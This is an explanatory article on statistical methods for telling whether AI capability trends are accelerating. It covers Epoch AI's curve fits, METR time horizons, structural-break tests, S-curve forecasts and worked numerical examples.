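| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
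| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Rises at a speed that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t nears t₀ |

The piecewise option uses BIC to decide whether a breakpoint is worth its extra parameters.

The curve names in this table describe y, which for METR's measure is the logarithm of the time horizon. For that measure, a line therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, and the curve labelled "exponential" means double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially.

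Epoch AI also prevented the five smooth curves below the piecewise line from bending downward. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown, and no curve could level off at a ceiling. The study therefore compared steady progress mainly with faster progress and did not test for an S-curve.

### Which models to include

The usual series includes only record-setting models, so it follows the frontier and leaves out small, cheap models not meant to set records. But a company that releases many slightly better versions contributes more points than one that waits for a single large improvement.

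Epoch AI therefore prepared each metric in three other ways. One kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the number of minor variants did not matter. Another recorded the best score available on each day, which gives every month about the same weight however many models came out in it.

A chart of the daily maximum score can seem to accelerate just because a company releases models more often. Suppose the underlying ability of a company's models rises by a steady 12 points a year. If the company releases one model a year, its best public score is on average 6 points behind that ability. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average lag to half a point, so the chart gains an extra 5.5 points during the switch even though progress has not sped up.

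The fourth preparation avoids this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for every day. In the example, these values lie exactly on the underlying trend before and after the switch. However, the daily values add no information, since a year with four records yields 365 points from only four measurements.

Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same under all four preparations. More frequent releases are therefore unlikely to explain the acceleration it found.

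### Predicting later scores

An out-of-sample test is the most direct check on a flexible curve, because a curve that has merely fitted the noise will usually predict badly. Ho and colleagues ran a simple version with their combined scale of AI ability and found that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. Acceleration would produce such an underestimate, but so could chance, since they tested only one starting date.

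Epoch AI repeated the test from many starting dates. Its procedure, called expanding-window cross-validation, has four steps:

1. Fit every curve to the earliest data, with enough observations to give each curve at least four or five points.
2. Use each curve to predict the later scores, and record its errors.
3. Add the next observation to the fitting data and repeat.
4. Average each curve's errors over all the starting dates.

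The first forecasts started from January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main forecast horizon in advance, so it could not later pick the one with the most striking result. A longer forecast horizon separates the curves better but leaves fewer forecasts to score.

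The six invented scores show that the result of such a test can depend on a single forecast. The first four scores have no overall curvature, so the line and the quadratic both predict 29.5 for the fifth, which is actually 31. With the fifth score included, the line predicts 38.1 for the sixth and the quadratic predicts 39.6. The actual score is 41, so the quadratic is closer, but the line would have been closer if the score had been 38.

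To check whether its rankings were similarly fragile, Epoch AI compared the curves again after leaving out one observation at a time, or one continuous tenth of the data for the daily series. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves, so in a series of 20 models or fewer, removing a single model could be enough to add a curve. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not a formal statistical test. It gives a list of curves that remain plausible, without a probability for each.

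The choice of curves also involves some hindsight. Epoch AI included a curve with a separate line for reasoning models, whose importance was clear by April 2026. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to include that curve. The later scores were out of sample for the slopes, but not for the decision to give reasoning models their own line.

### What the study found

The ECI, METR's time horizon and the Combined Math Index were the three metrics that accelerated relative to a single line fitted to the data from 2023 onward. The reasoning split, which has a jump and a slope two to three times steeper, gave the best forecasts across the three, though several curves that bend upward throughout did nearly as well on individual metrics.

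Epoch AI fitted the two lines to the ECI again in September 2026, using 10 record-setting non-reasoning models and 13 record-setting reasoning models. The non-reasoning line rose 6 points a year and the reasoning line rose 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. The jump was therefore 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. The change in slope has since mattered more, because it adds about 8 points every year.

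The follow-up also gives a range for the next record-setting model, which allows for errors in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line. For 10 December 2026, the central forecast is 169, with a 90% range from 165 to 175. That ten-point range equals more than eight months of progress at the current slope, so a single new model can rarely show that the trend has changed. However, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier reasoning trend.

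"Reasoning model" is also an imprecise label. Around the same time, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The study shows that progress sped up when these changes arrived together, but it cannot separate their effects.

On WeirdML V2, the metric that did not accelerate, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. If that is right, the speed-up may depend on the kind of work.

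But the WeirdML result is weak evidence of steady progress. The series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the earlier slope is hard to estimate and a real acceleration might not show up.

The three positive results come mostly from programming and mathematics, where AI companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. Software can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

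### Different forecasts from the same time horizons

The evidence for a faster trend since 2024 does not settle whether growth has kept accelerating since then. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* examined that question with METR's results on individual tasks, up to GPT-5.2. It fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time and found that they matched the data about equally well. Their forecasts for when the 50% time horizon will reach two lengths were very different:

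| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The line has a doubling time of about 4.3 months. The quadratic puts the 125-year date more than two and a half years earlier than the line does. Each curve's date is also uncertain, with a 95% range of July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic and June 2031 to October 2033 for the line. According to the post, all its ranges are too narrow because it treats METR's human working times as exact.

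The post also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the fit's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

These results are compatible with Epoch AI's. The post's main data begin at about the point where the trend became steeper, so they include little of the slower period before it. When the post added METR's older results, the data had a visible kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well, but the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

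The choice of measure can also change which curve looks best. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that super-exponential growth does not yet have much support in METR's own measure, which requires the same success rate on tasks of every length. It finds more support with a measure that requires a model to be as reliable as people. People also fail more often on long tasks, so the required success rate falls as tasks get longer.

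## Testing for a break in the trend

A trend break is the simplest kind of acceleration to test for, because it involves only two slopes and one date. The main difficulty is choosing the date, since anyone who searches a chart for the best place to bend a line will find one, even if the series grows steadily.

### Two lines that meet

The usual model is a piecewise linear regression with one breakpoint:

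y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the break date. The last term is zero before τ and rises steadily after it, so the slope is b before the break and b + c afterwards, and the two lines meet at τ. If the analyst fixes τ, least squares gives a, b and c as it does for a single line. If τ is unknown, the analyst repeats the fit for every candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

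The six invented half-yearly scores used earlier are 0, 7, 15, 22, 31 and 41. Fitting a single line to them leaves a sum of squared residuals of 5.1. Adding a break at the second, third, fourth or fifth score lowers this sum to 3.2, 2.3, 0.4 or 1.1, respectively. The search therefore places the break at the fourth score, where the sum is smallest. The slope is 7.3 points per half-year before the break and 9.4 after it.

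All four curves with a break fit better than the single line, but adding a parameter nearly always improves the fit. A test has to show whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

### What the search costs

The Chow test is for a date that the analyst fixed in advance, such as a product launch. It compares the sum of squared residuals of a single trend, RSS₀, with that of the broken trend, RSS₁:

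F = ((RSS₀ − RSS₁) / q) / (RSS₁ / (n − k))

Here n is the number of observations, q is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and k is the number of coefficients in the model with the break. With one changing coefficient and a large sample, F exceeds 6.6 by chance about 1% of the time.

That threshold is too low for an analyst who searched for the break date. Ten unrelated tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so searching over dates raises the risk by less than that, but still considerably.

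The standard remedy, called the sup-F test, is to compare the largest F with the values that the largest F takes by chance. Richard Quandt proposed using the maximum in 1960, and Donald Andrews gave the general treatment in 1993 (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). For one changing coefficient, the 1% threshold is 12.16, according to Hansen's 2012 lecture slides, *Structural Breaks*. If the date were fixed in advance, chance would produce an F that high only about once in 2,000 tests.

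Hansen recommends leaving out candidate break dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, because a line fitted to a few points at the edge can have almost any slope. In a four-year series with evenly spaced scores, the test then can't place a break in the latest seven months, which is usually the period people are arguing about.

Andrews proposed another test for a break at the end of a sample. It measures how badly the overall trend fits the last few observations, then compares that with how badly it fits every earlier run of the same length. With 14 older records and three new ones, the test has only 12 earlier runs to compare. Even if the trend fit the new records worse than all 12, that would be only modest evidence of a break.

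### Several breaks and drifting series

A series may also break more than once. A temporary speed-up has two breaks, and a test that allows only one can miss it because the slope returns to its original value. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods that estimate several break dates together by minimising the total sum of squared residuals. Casini and Perron recommend first testing for no breaks against an unknown number of breaks, up to a chosen limit. If that test finds evidence of a break, the analyst can test whether each further break improves the fit enough. For a linear trend, estimating the dates one at a time can give the wrong dates, so the analyst should estimate them together. The ECI series has only 17 records, which are too few to support many breaks.

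A lasting shock can be mistaken for a change in the trend. If one company makes a breakthrough and others copy it, scores stay above their old trend line even if the underlying rate of progress has not changed. Casini and Perron warn that break tests can give too many false alarms when shocks persist in this way. They describe tests for a change in trend that allow for either temporary or permanent shocks.

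### Simulating a steady trend

Andrews's thresholds assume a large sample and explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time. An AI trend chart usually has a small sample, and its explanatory variable is the calendar date, which only rises. The safer approach is to simulate the null hypothesis, in this case that the trend has no break:

1. Fit a single line to the real scores.
2. Generate at least 1,000 artificial series around that line, at the same dates and with realistic errors.
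3. Search each artificial series for its best break, using the same rules as for the real one.
4. Count how often the largest F equals or exceeds the real one. That share is the p-value.

The simulation should copy the whole procedure. If the real series includes only record-setting models, each artificial series should start with all models and then keep only those that set records.

Hansen shows how much this can matter, using a model of US GDP fitted to quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72 for seven changing coefficients, and the standard p-value was 0.008. Simulating the null distribution raised the p-value to 0.106, so the break was no longer significant. But in a test for a change in the size of GDP's fluctuations, the break in the early 1980s remained highly significant after simulation.

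Unequal errors are another reason to simulate. In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the errors vary in size, and they addressed this with a simulation that preserves those differences. The same problem affects the ECI, because its older scores are much less certain than its recent ones.

### The ECI break of April 2024

Epoch AI searched 5,000 dates for a break in its series of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025. The best date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

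| Estimate | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The published fit statistics imply an F value of about 10 for the change in slope. If the break date had been fixed in advance, a steady trend would produce an F value at least this large about 0.7% of the time. Because the date was instead found by searching, the probability rises to roughly 4%, assuming independent errors with equal variance. The break therefore narrowly passes the usual 5% test, under assumptions that make a break easier to find.

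Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of its data. The broken line beat the single line on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. This shows that the result does not depend on one or two models, but it doesn't measure how often a steady trend would produce the same bend, because every resample came from scores that already contained the bend.

The estimated date of the break could be too early. It falls five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and its 90% interval ends before that release. The model's two lines have to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. The later fit, which has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, includes a jump, and its lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A jump in September could therefore appear as a bend in the spring.

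The evidence for the slower period before the break is limited. Only six of the 17 records came out before April 2024, and four of those came out within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. Epoch AI advises caution with ECI values for models from before 2023, which have few benchmark scores. Gopher, the first model in the series, has a confidence interval of 82 to 110, about four times as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's.

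Most of the uncertainty in the earliest scores is on the low side, and lower early scores would mean faster early progress. If the true scores of all four early models were 10 points lower, which their intervals allow, a two-line fit with the same break date would have slopes of 12.8 and 15.0, and the acceleration would shrink from 85% to about 16%. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. However, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus then remain before the break, and GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133.

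Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024 using their original capability scale. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. By their conversion formula, this would cut the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 6.4 months to 3.3. The ECI uses the same method and much of the same data, so the two results are largely not independent. METR's measure uses different tasks, and Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in it in October 2024.

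A significant break also doesn't prove the change was sudden, because a gradual acceleration can make two lines fit better than one. The April 2024 analysis did not include a smooth accelerating curve, but Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves did.

### How soon a test can detect a doubling

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how quickly their method would detect a new acceleration. They simulated models whose ability rose at a steady rate until that rate increased by a known factor, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. One example had 600 models released over ten years, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one break to the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a chosen factor.

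At the baseline noise level, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. An eightfold speed-up was not much easier to detect than a doubling.

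This speed came with many false alarms. When the simulated trend had no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose the pace really doubles in 20 of 100 periods and the method detects all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about two in five alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. The break they identified in April 2024 fell just short of the twofold threshold they used for real data.

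The simulated noise may also be too low. The paper's example uses noise of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points, but the 17 real records scatter around Epoch AI's two lines by about 3 points.

### Choosing the date after seeing the jump

When a series is short, the measured change in slope can depend heavily on where the break is placed. In April 2026, Anthropic tested for a change of slope in the AECI, its own version of the index, by placing a break at each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

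The two fits use the same scores and give nearly the same earlier slope. They differ because only one new record, Mythos Preview, follows Opus 4.6, and it came out 61 days later. If each score has an error of 2 points, the slope between the two models has a standard error of about 17 points a year. Reporting only the 4.28 would present one unusually good model as a new rate of progress.

Anthropic published the full range, called the error bars quite large and said it did not know whether the trend would continue. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, which recalculates the index at each past release date using only the data available then. This can show whether every new model looks like a trend break when it first comes out, which can happen when the newest score is too high.

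Results from later models were mixed. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted in the comments on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it. In July, the blogger thezvi reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 162.1 and described it as the first Opus on the Mythos trend line. The gain therefore lasted and spread to another model line. But a one-off jump can also produce a lasting gain, so this does not establish that the slope changed.

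### How long to wait

A simple formula gives the precision of a slope. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

SE = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ is the release date of each model in years and t̄ is the average date. Suppose σ is 2 points and a new record-setting model comes out every two months. Four models then span six months. Their dates lie 0.25 and 0.083 years on either side of the average, so the squares sum to 0.139, and the standard error is 2/√0.139, or 5.4 points a year.

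| Models | Time span | Standard error of slope | Change detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 5.4 points a year | 15 points a year |
| 7 | 12 months | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 18 months | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 13 | 24 months | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, the usual multiple for a test at the 5% level. This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old slope exactly and chose the break date in advance, so real tests need more time.

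On the ECI, a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year would take at least six months to detect reliably, and a rise from 15 to 22 would take about a year to detect. If the noise is 3 points, as the scatter of the real records suggests, every figure in the last two columns increases by half.

Adding models reduces the standard error less than extending the period they cover. Four evenly spaced models in six months give a standard error of 5.4 points a year. Using eight models in the same six months lowers it to 4.3, while spreading the original four over a year lowers it to 2.7. A burst of releases in one quarter therefore does little to establish a new trend, especially if the models come from one company and share the same strengths.

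### The "jolting" proposal

A break test checks for one change of slope. Orban instead proposes detecting rising acceleration directly by estimating the third derivative of AI capability, which he calls a jolt. His procedure smooths the scores, fits a flexible curve and calculates its derivatives. It then checks the height, shape and duration of any peaks.

In simulations, the detector found 95% of the built-in jolts at low noise and 85% at high noise, with false-alarm rates of 5% and 15%. Orban did not test it on real AI scores and says that doing so will require suitable long-term data.

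Such data would have to be extremely precise, because each successive derivative magnifies the noise. To estimate a slope from evenly spaced scores, one can subtract neighbouring scores and divide by the interval d between them. Repeating this gives the second and third derivatives. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the standard errors of the three estimates are √2·σ/d, √6·σ/d² and √20·σ/d³. If σ is 2 points and the scores are two months apart, these errors are 17 points a year, 176 points a year² and about 1,900 points a year³.

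Smoothing over a longer period helps a great deal, but the pattern remains. Over two years, with 13 models, the standard errors from a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic are:

| Quantity | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Slope | 0.9 points a year |
| Second derivative | 3.2 points a year² |
| Third derivative | 18 points a year³ |

If the slope rose evenly from 8 to 15 points a year over those two years, the second derivative would be 3.5, barely more than its standard error. Two years of data would therefore not be enough to reliably distinguish this acceleration from a steady trend. The third derivative would be far less certain.

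The third derivative is also unnecessary, because it is positive on a raw scale even when growth is steadily exponential. A positive second derivative on a log scale, or on the ECI itself, is enough to show super-exponential growth. A quadratic fit or a comparison of slopes tests for this with much less noise.

### A checklist before the data arrive

Smoothing involves many choices, and Orban suggests that analysts might preregister their settings, which means publishing them before looking at the results. The same precaution is useful for any break test. A plan should state:

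1. **The series.** Name the metric, its version and the rule for including models. Say what will happen if the publisher revises old scores.
2. **The steady trend.** Give the scale, the starting date and the slope expected without acceleration, such as 14 ECI points a year.
3. **The break date.** Either name one date and the reason for it, or give the full range to be searched.
4. **The smallest change that counts.** A rise from 14 to 15 points a year may be real but unimportant.
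5. **The noise.** Estimate it from repeated tests or older residuals, and allow for errors that several models share.
6. **The false-alarm rate.** Choose a limit such as 5%, and simulate steady trends to find the threshold that achieves it.
7. **The waiting time.** Set the number of models and months in advance. Testing again after every release gives chance another opportunity each time, so the simulation must include any early looks.
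8. **The robustness checks.** Repeat the test without the first record, without the latest one and without any single company's models. Report every break date tried.
9. **The prediction.** State which later scores would count against the claim. With 2-point noise and an old slope of 14, for example, seven new records over the next 12 months should show a slope of at least 18.6 before anyone announces an acceleration.

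## Telling acceleration from the early part of an S-curve

Growth in any metric must slow eventually, so people often respond to a steep chart by saying that it shows only the first half of an S-curve. But early data provide very little evidence of when growth will slow, because S-curves with very different ceilings start out nearly the same.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

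x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the very start, and m is the midpoint, the date when x reaches K/2. The growth rate at any date is

g = r·(1 − x/K).

At 1% of the ceiling, x still grows at 99% of its original rate. At the midpoint, it grows at half its original rate. The midpoint is also the inflection point, where the gains per month peak.

Far below the ceiling, the formula is close to the exponential K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt). K and m appear only in the product K·e^(−rm), so a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can cancel out. If a quantity initially doubles every seven months, making the ceiling ten times higher and the midpoint 23 months later leaves the early curve almost unchanged. The two curves below both start at 1 with that growth rate.

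| Month | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 14 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3% |
| 21 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6% |
| 28 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 13% |
| 35 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 27% |
| 42 | 39.3 | 60.2 | 53% |
| 56 | 72.1 | 204 | 183% |
| 70 | 91.2 | 506 | 455% |

With measurement errors of 20%, an analyst could hardly tell the curves apart in the first 28 months, although one will end up ten times as high as the other.

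The only evidence about the ceiling is how much growth has already slowed. Rearranging the growth formula gives K = x / (1 − g/r), where K is the ceiling, x is the current value, g is the current growth rate and r is the original rate. If x is 10 and g is 95% of r, give or take five percentage points, the best estimate of the ceiling is 200, but the range runs from 100 to infinity. METR does not fit logistic curves to its time horizons partly because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

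A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start. The curve can look like a hockey stick on a linear axis, but on a log axis it always bends downward. An upward bend on a log plot therefore cannot be the early part of a single logistic curve, but it can appear when a new S-curve is added to older growth.

### How S-curves add up

The airspeed record rose through a succession of S-curves. The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation, ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h. That record still stands because nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

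Such a succession can produce exponential growth. Suppose each new S-curve has a ceiling R times as high as the last one, and its midpoint comes T years later. After T years, each curve reaches the stage the previous one had reached, but at R times the height, so the total is multiplied by R. The total grows at an average rate of ln R / T as long as new curves keep arriving on schedule. If they arrive later or add less, growth slows.

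Growth is uneven within each cycle. With R = 10, T = 4 years and a starting growth rate of 1.5 a year for each curve, the total grows 2.4-fold in the two years after a midpoint and 4.1-fold in the next two. Its average doubling time falls from about 19 months to 12 and then rises again, although the long-run trend is steady. Someone who saw only one cycle could easily report an acceleration.

A single new S-curve on top of an old trend has a similar effect. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months, and a new training method gradually adds another 3.4 doublings along a logistic curve. If progress is twice as fast as usual at the middle of that curve, the doubling times are:

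| Time from the middle of the new S-curve | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Two years before | 6.5 months |
| One year before | 4.9 months |
| At the middle | 3.5 months |
| One year after | 4.9 months |
| Two years after | 6.5 months |

Halfway through, an analyst would have two years of data with steadily shrinking doubling times. A super-exponential curve would fit them well but forecast far too much growth. The gain would last, though, leaving the time horizon about ten times as long as on the old trend.

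### A forecast of an early plateau

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that METR's data already fit an S-curve. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It made two forecasts.

One paper fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the inflection point had already passed. That is a strong claim, because a logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. The fit minimised squared errors in raw hours, so it depended mainly on the few newest models, which have the longest horizons.

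The second forecast came from a model that multiplies two components, base capability and reasoning capability, each following its own S-curve. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so strong growth in reasoning can keep the total rising after base capability has slowed. The paper put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning capability at 6 June 2026.

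This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. The plateau follows largely from the model's design, because each logistic component eventually slows and growth must fade unless a third component arrives. The paper explicitly assumes that progress will plateau without another breakthrough, and leaves specialists to judge how likely one is. It calls its multiplication rule plausible but in need of validation, and says it aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

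### How the forecasts have done

In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the single S-curve had passed its midpoint by then, its ceiling was at most twice that, or about ten hours. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the S-curve forecast first among its examples of slowdowns predicted too early, because the next model released did not follow the curve.

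The result for Opus 4.6 did not settle the matter by itself. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's true horizon could have been below ten hours. But METR's next record, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours. The single S-curve is hard to defend now that two records have exceeded its supposed ceiling.

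Neither result tests the two-component model, because it predicted nearly the same time horizons as METR's exponential until July. So far, the data since then don't fit it either. The ECI behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, so it should flatten if time horizons plateau. But Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at about 163 in early July, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. At five points per doubling, that gap corresponds to a time horizon more than four times as long.

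METR's own update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found no plateau. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still on an exponential path after METR added much longer tasks.

Office work provides some contrary evidence. Naam found that the length of tasks AI completed inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a reason not to assume that all kinds of work follow the same curve, although growing more slowly than a steep forecast is not the same as reaching a plateau.

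*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also argues that anyone who predicts a plateau soon should explain its cause, for example by modelling the growth of data centres and the improvement of algorithms. For those without such a model, the post recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another s years is s / (T + s). The post dates the AI trend from 2019, so T is seven, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

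That number depends on which trend one means. The faster trend dates only from 2024. If it began with the first reasoning models that September, it is 2.25 years old, and the same formula gives a 47% chance that it ends within two years. The post's other examples, forecasts of birth rates and solar power, are all slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often. Human population growth, by contrast, did slow down while the hyperbolic curve still seemed to fit.

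### Growth from a low base

A more specific argument for a slowdown concerns the cost of reinforcement learning. AI companies first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. When the reinforcement learning stage is small, a company can make it many times larger at little cost.

Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Making reinforcement learning ten times larger raises the total from 101 to 110, a second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. The first two increases together roughly double the total cost, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain in capability, progress will be fast until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, and then slow.

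*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* used this argument to predict a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. It calculated that the fast period would still leave a lasting gain of about two years of progress. One reader commented that time horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model. The author replied that horizons at 50% success had not slowed as clearly, and waited for more data.

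The size of the boost was uncertain even as it happened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. It also noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. Five months later, with more models and METR's revised tasks, the estimated doubling time for 2025 was about 90 days.

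The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research and saw no strong diminishing returns.

Outsiders cannot check much of that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A new S-curve could also hide the end of an older one. For example, gains from reinforcement learning may be fading while help from AI research tools grows, and a measure of overall progress would show only their combined effect.

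### The case for ever-faster time horizons

Forecasters who expect further acceleration argue that later doublings of the time horizon may require less new ability than earlier ones, because long tasks depend on general skills such as planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. Someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the skills needed for a two-month project.

As a simple model of how this could work, suppose an AI system makes on average one serious error for every hour a task would take a person, and repairs a share q of its errors. Unrepaired errors then occur at a rate of 1 − q per hour, and the system has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person ln 2 / (1 − q) hours.

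| Share of errors repaired | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 hours |
| 60% | 1.7 hours |
| 70% | 2.3 hours |
| 80% | 3.5 hours |
| 90% | 6.9 hours |

Each row adds ten percentage points to q, but the horizon grows by 25% at first and by 100% at the end. It would become infinite if the system repaired every error. But this acceleration depends on q continuing to rise at the same speed. If the last errors are the hardest to notice, q will approach 100% more and more slowly, and the acceleration may disappear.

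*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for this effect with a measure based on human reliability, which doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The measure is the task length at which the success curves of people and models cross. When the curves have nearly the same slope, a small change in either one moves the crossing a long way, which partly explains the faster growth.

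Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 16 hours, people's is 8 hours, and people's curve has a slope of 0.3. If the model's horizon stays at 16 hours, the curves cross at 32 hours when the model's slope is 0.6, at 128 hours when it is 0.4, and at 16,384 hours when it is 0.33.

This explains how a follow-up post could be titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, or about 840,000 years. Commenters there describe the trend in models' slopes as quite noisy. Flatter success curves would be real evidence of better planning, but tracking the slopes directly is safer than tracking the point where two almost parallel curves meet.

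### When the test runs out first

Scores on a test can level off because the technology has reached a limit or because the test is too easy to measure further progress. A new, harder test can distinguish these cases. If newer models still beat older ones on it, the old test was too easy. If they do not, and several unrelated tests level off at the same time, a limit in the technology becomes more likely.

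METR's task suite has too few long tasks to measure long time horizons reliably. METR estimated the 50% horizon of the early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings, or 19 months of progress at the old doubling time of seven months. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, which is why METR marks results in this range as unreliable.

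With five tasks, luck matters a great deal. If a model has an even chance of mastering each one, it has a 37.5% chance of mastering at most one or at least four. Repeated attempts help only a little, because a model often passes or fails the same task every time. If a model passed every task in the suite, the best-fitting value for its horizon would be infinite, and any finite estimate would come from the analyst's assumptions.

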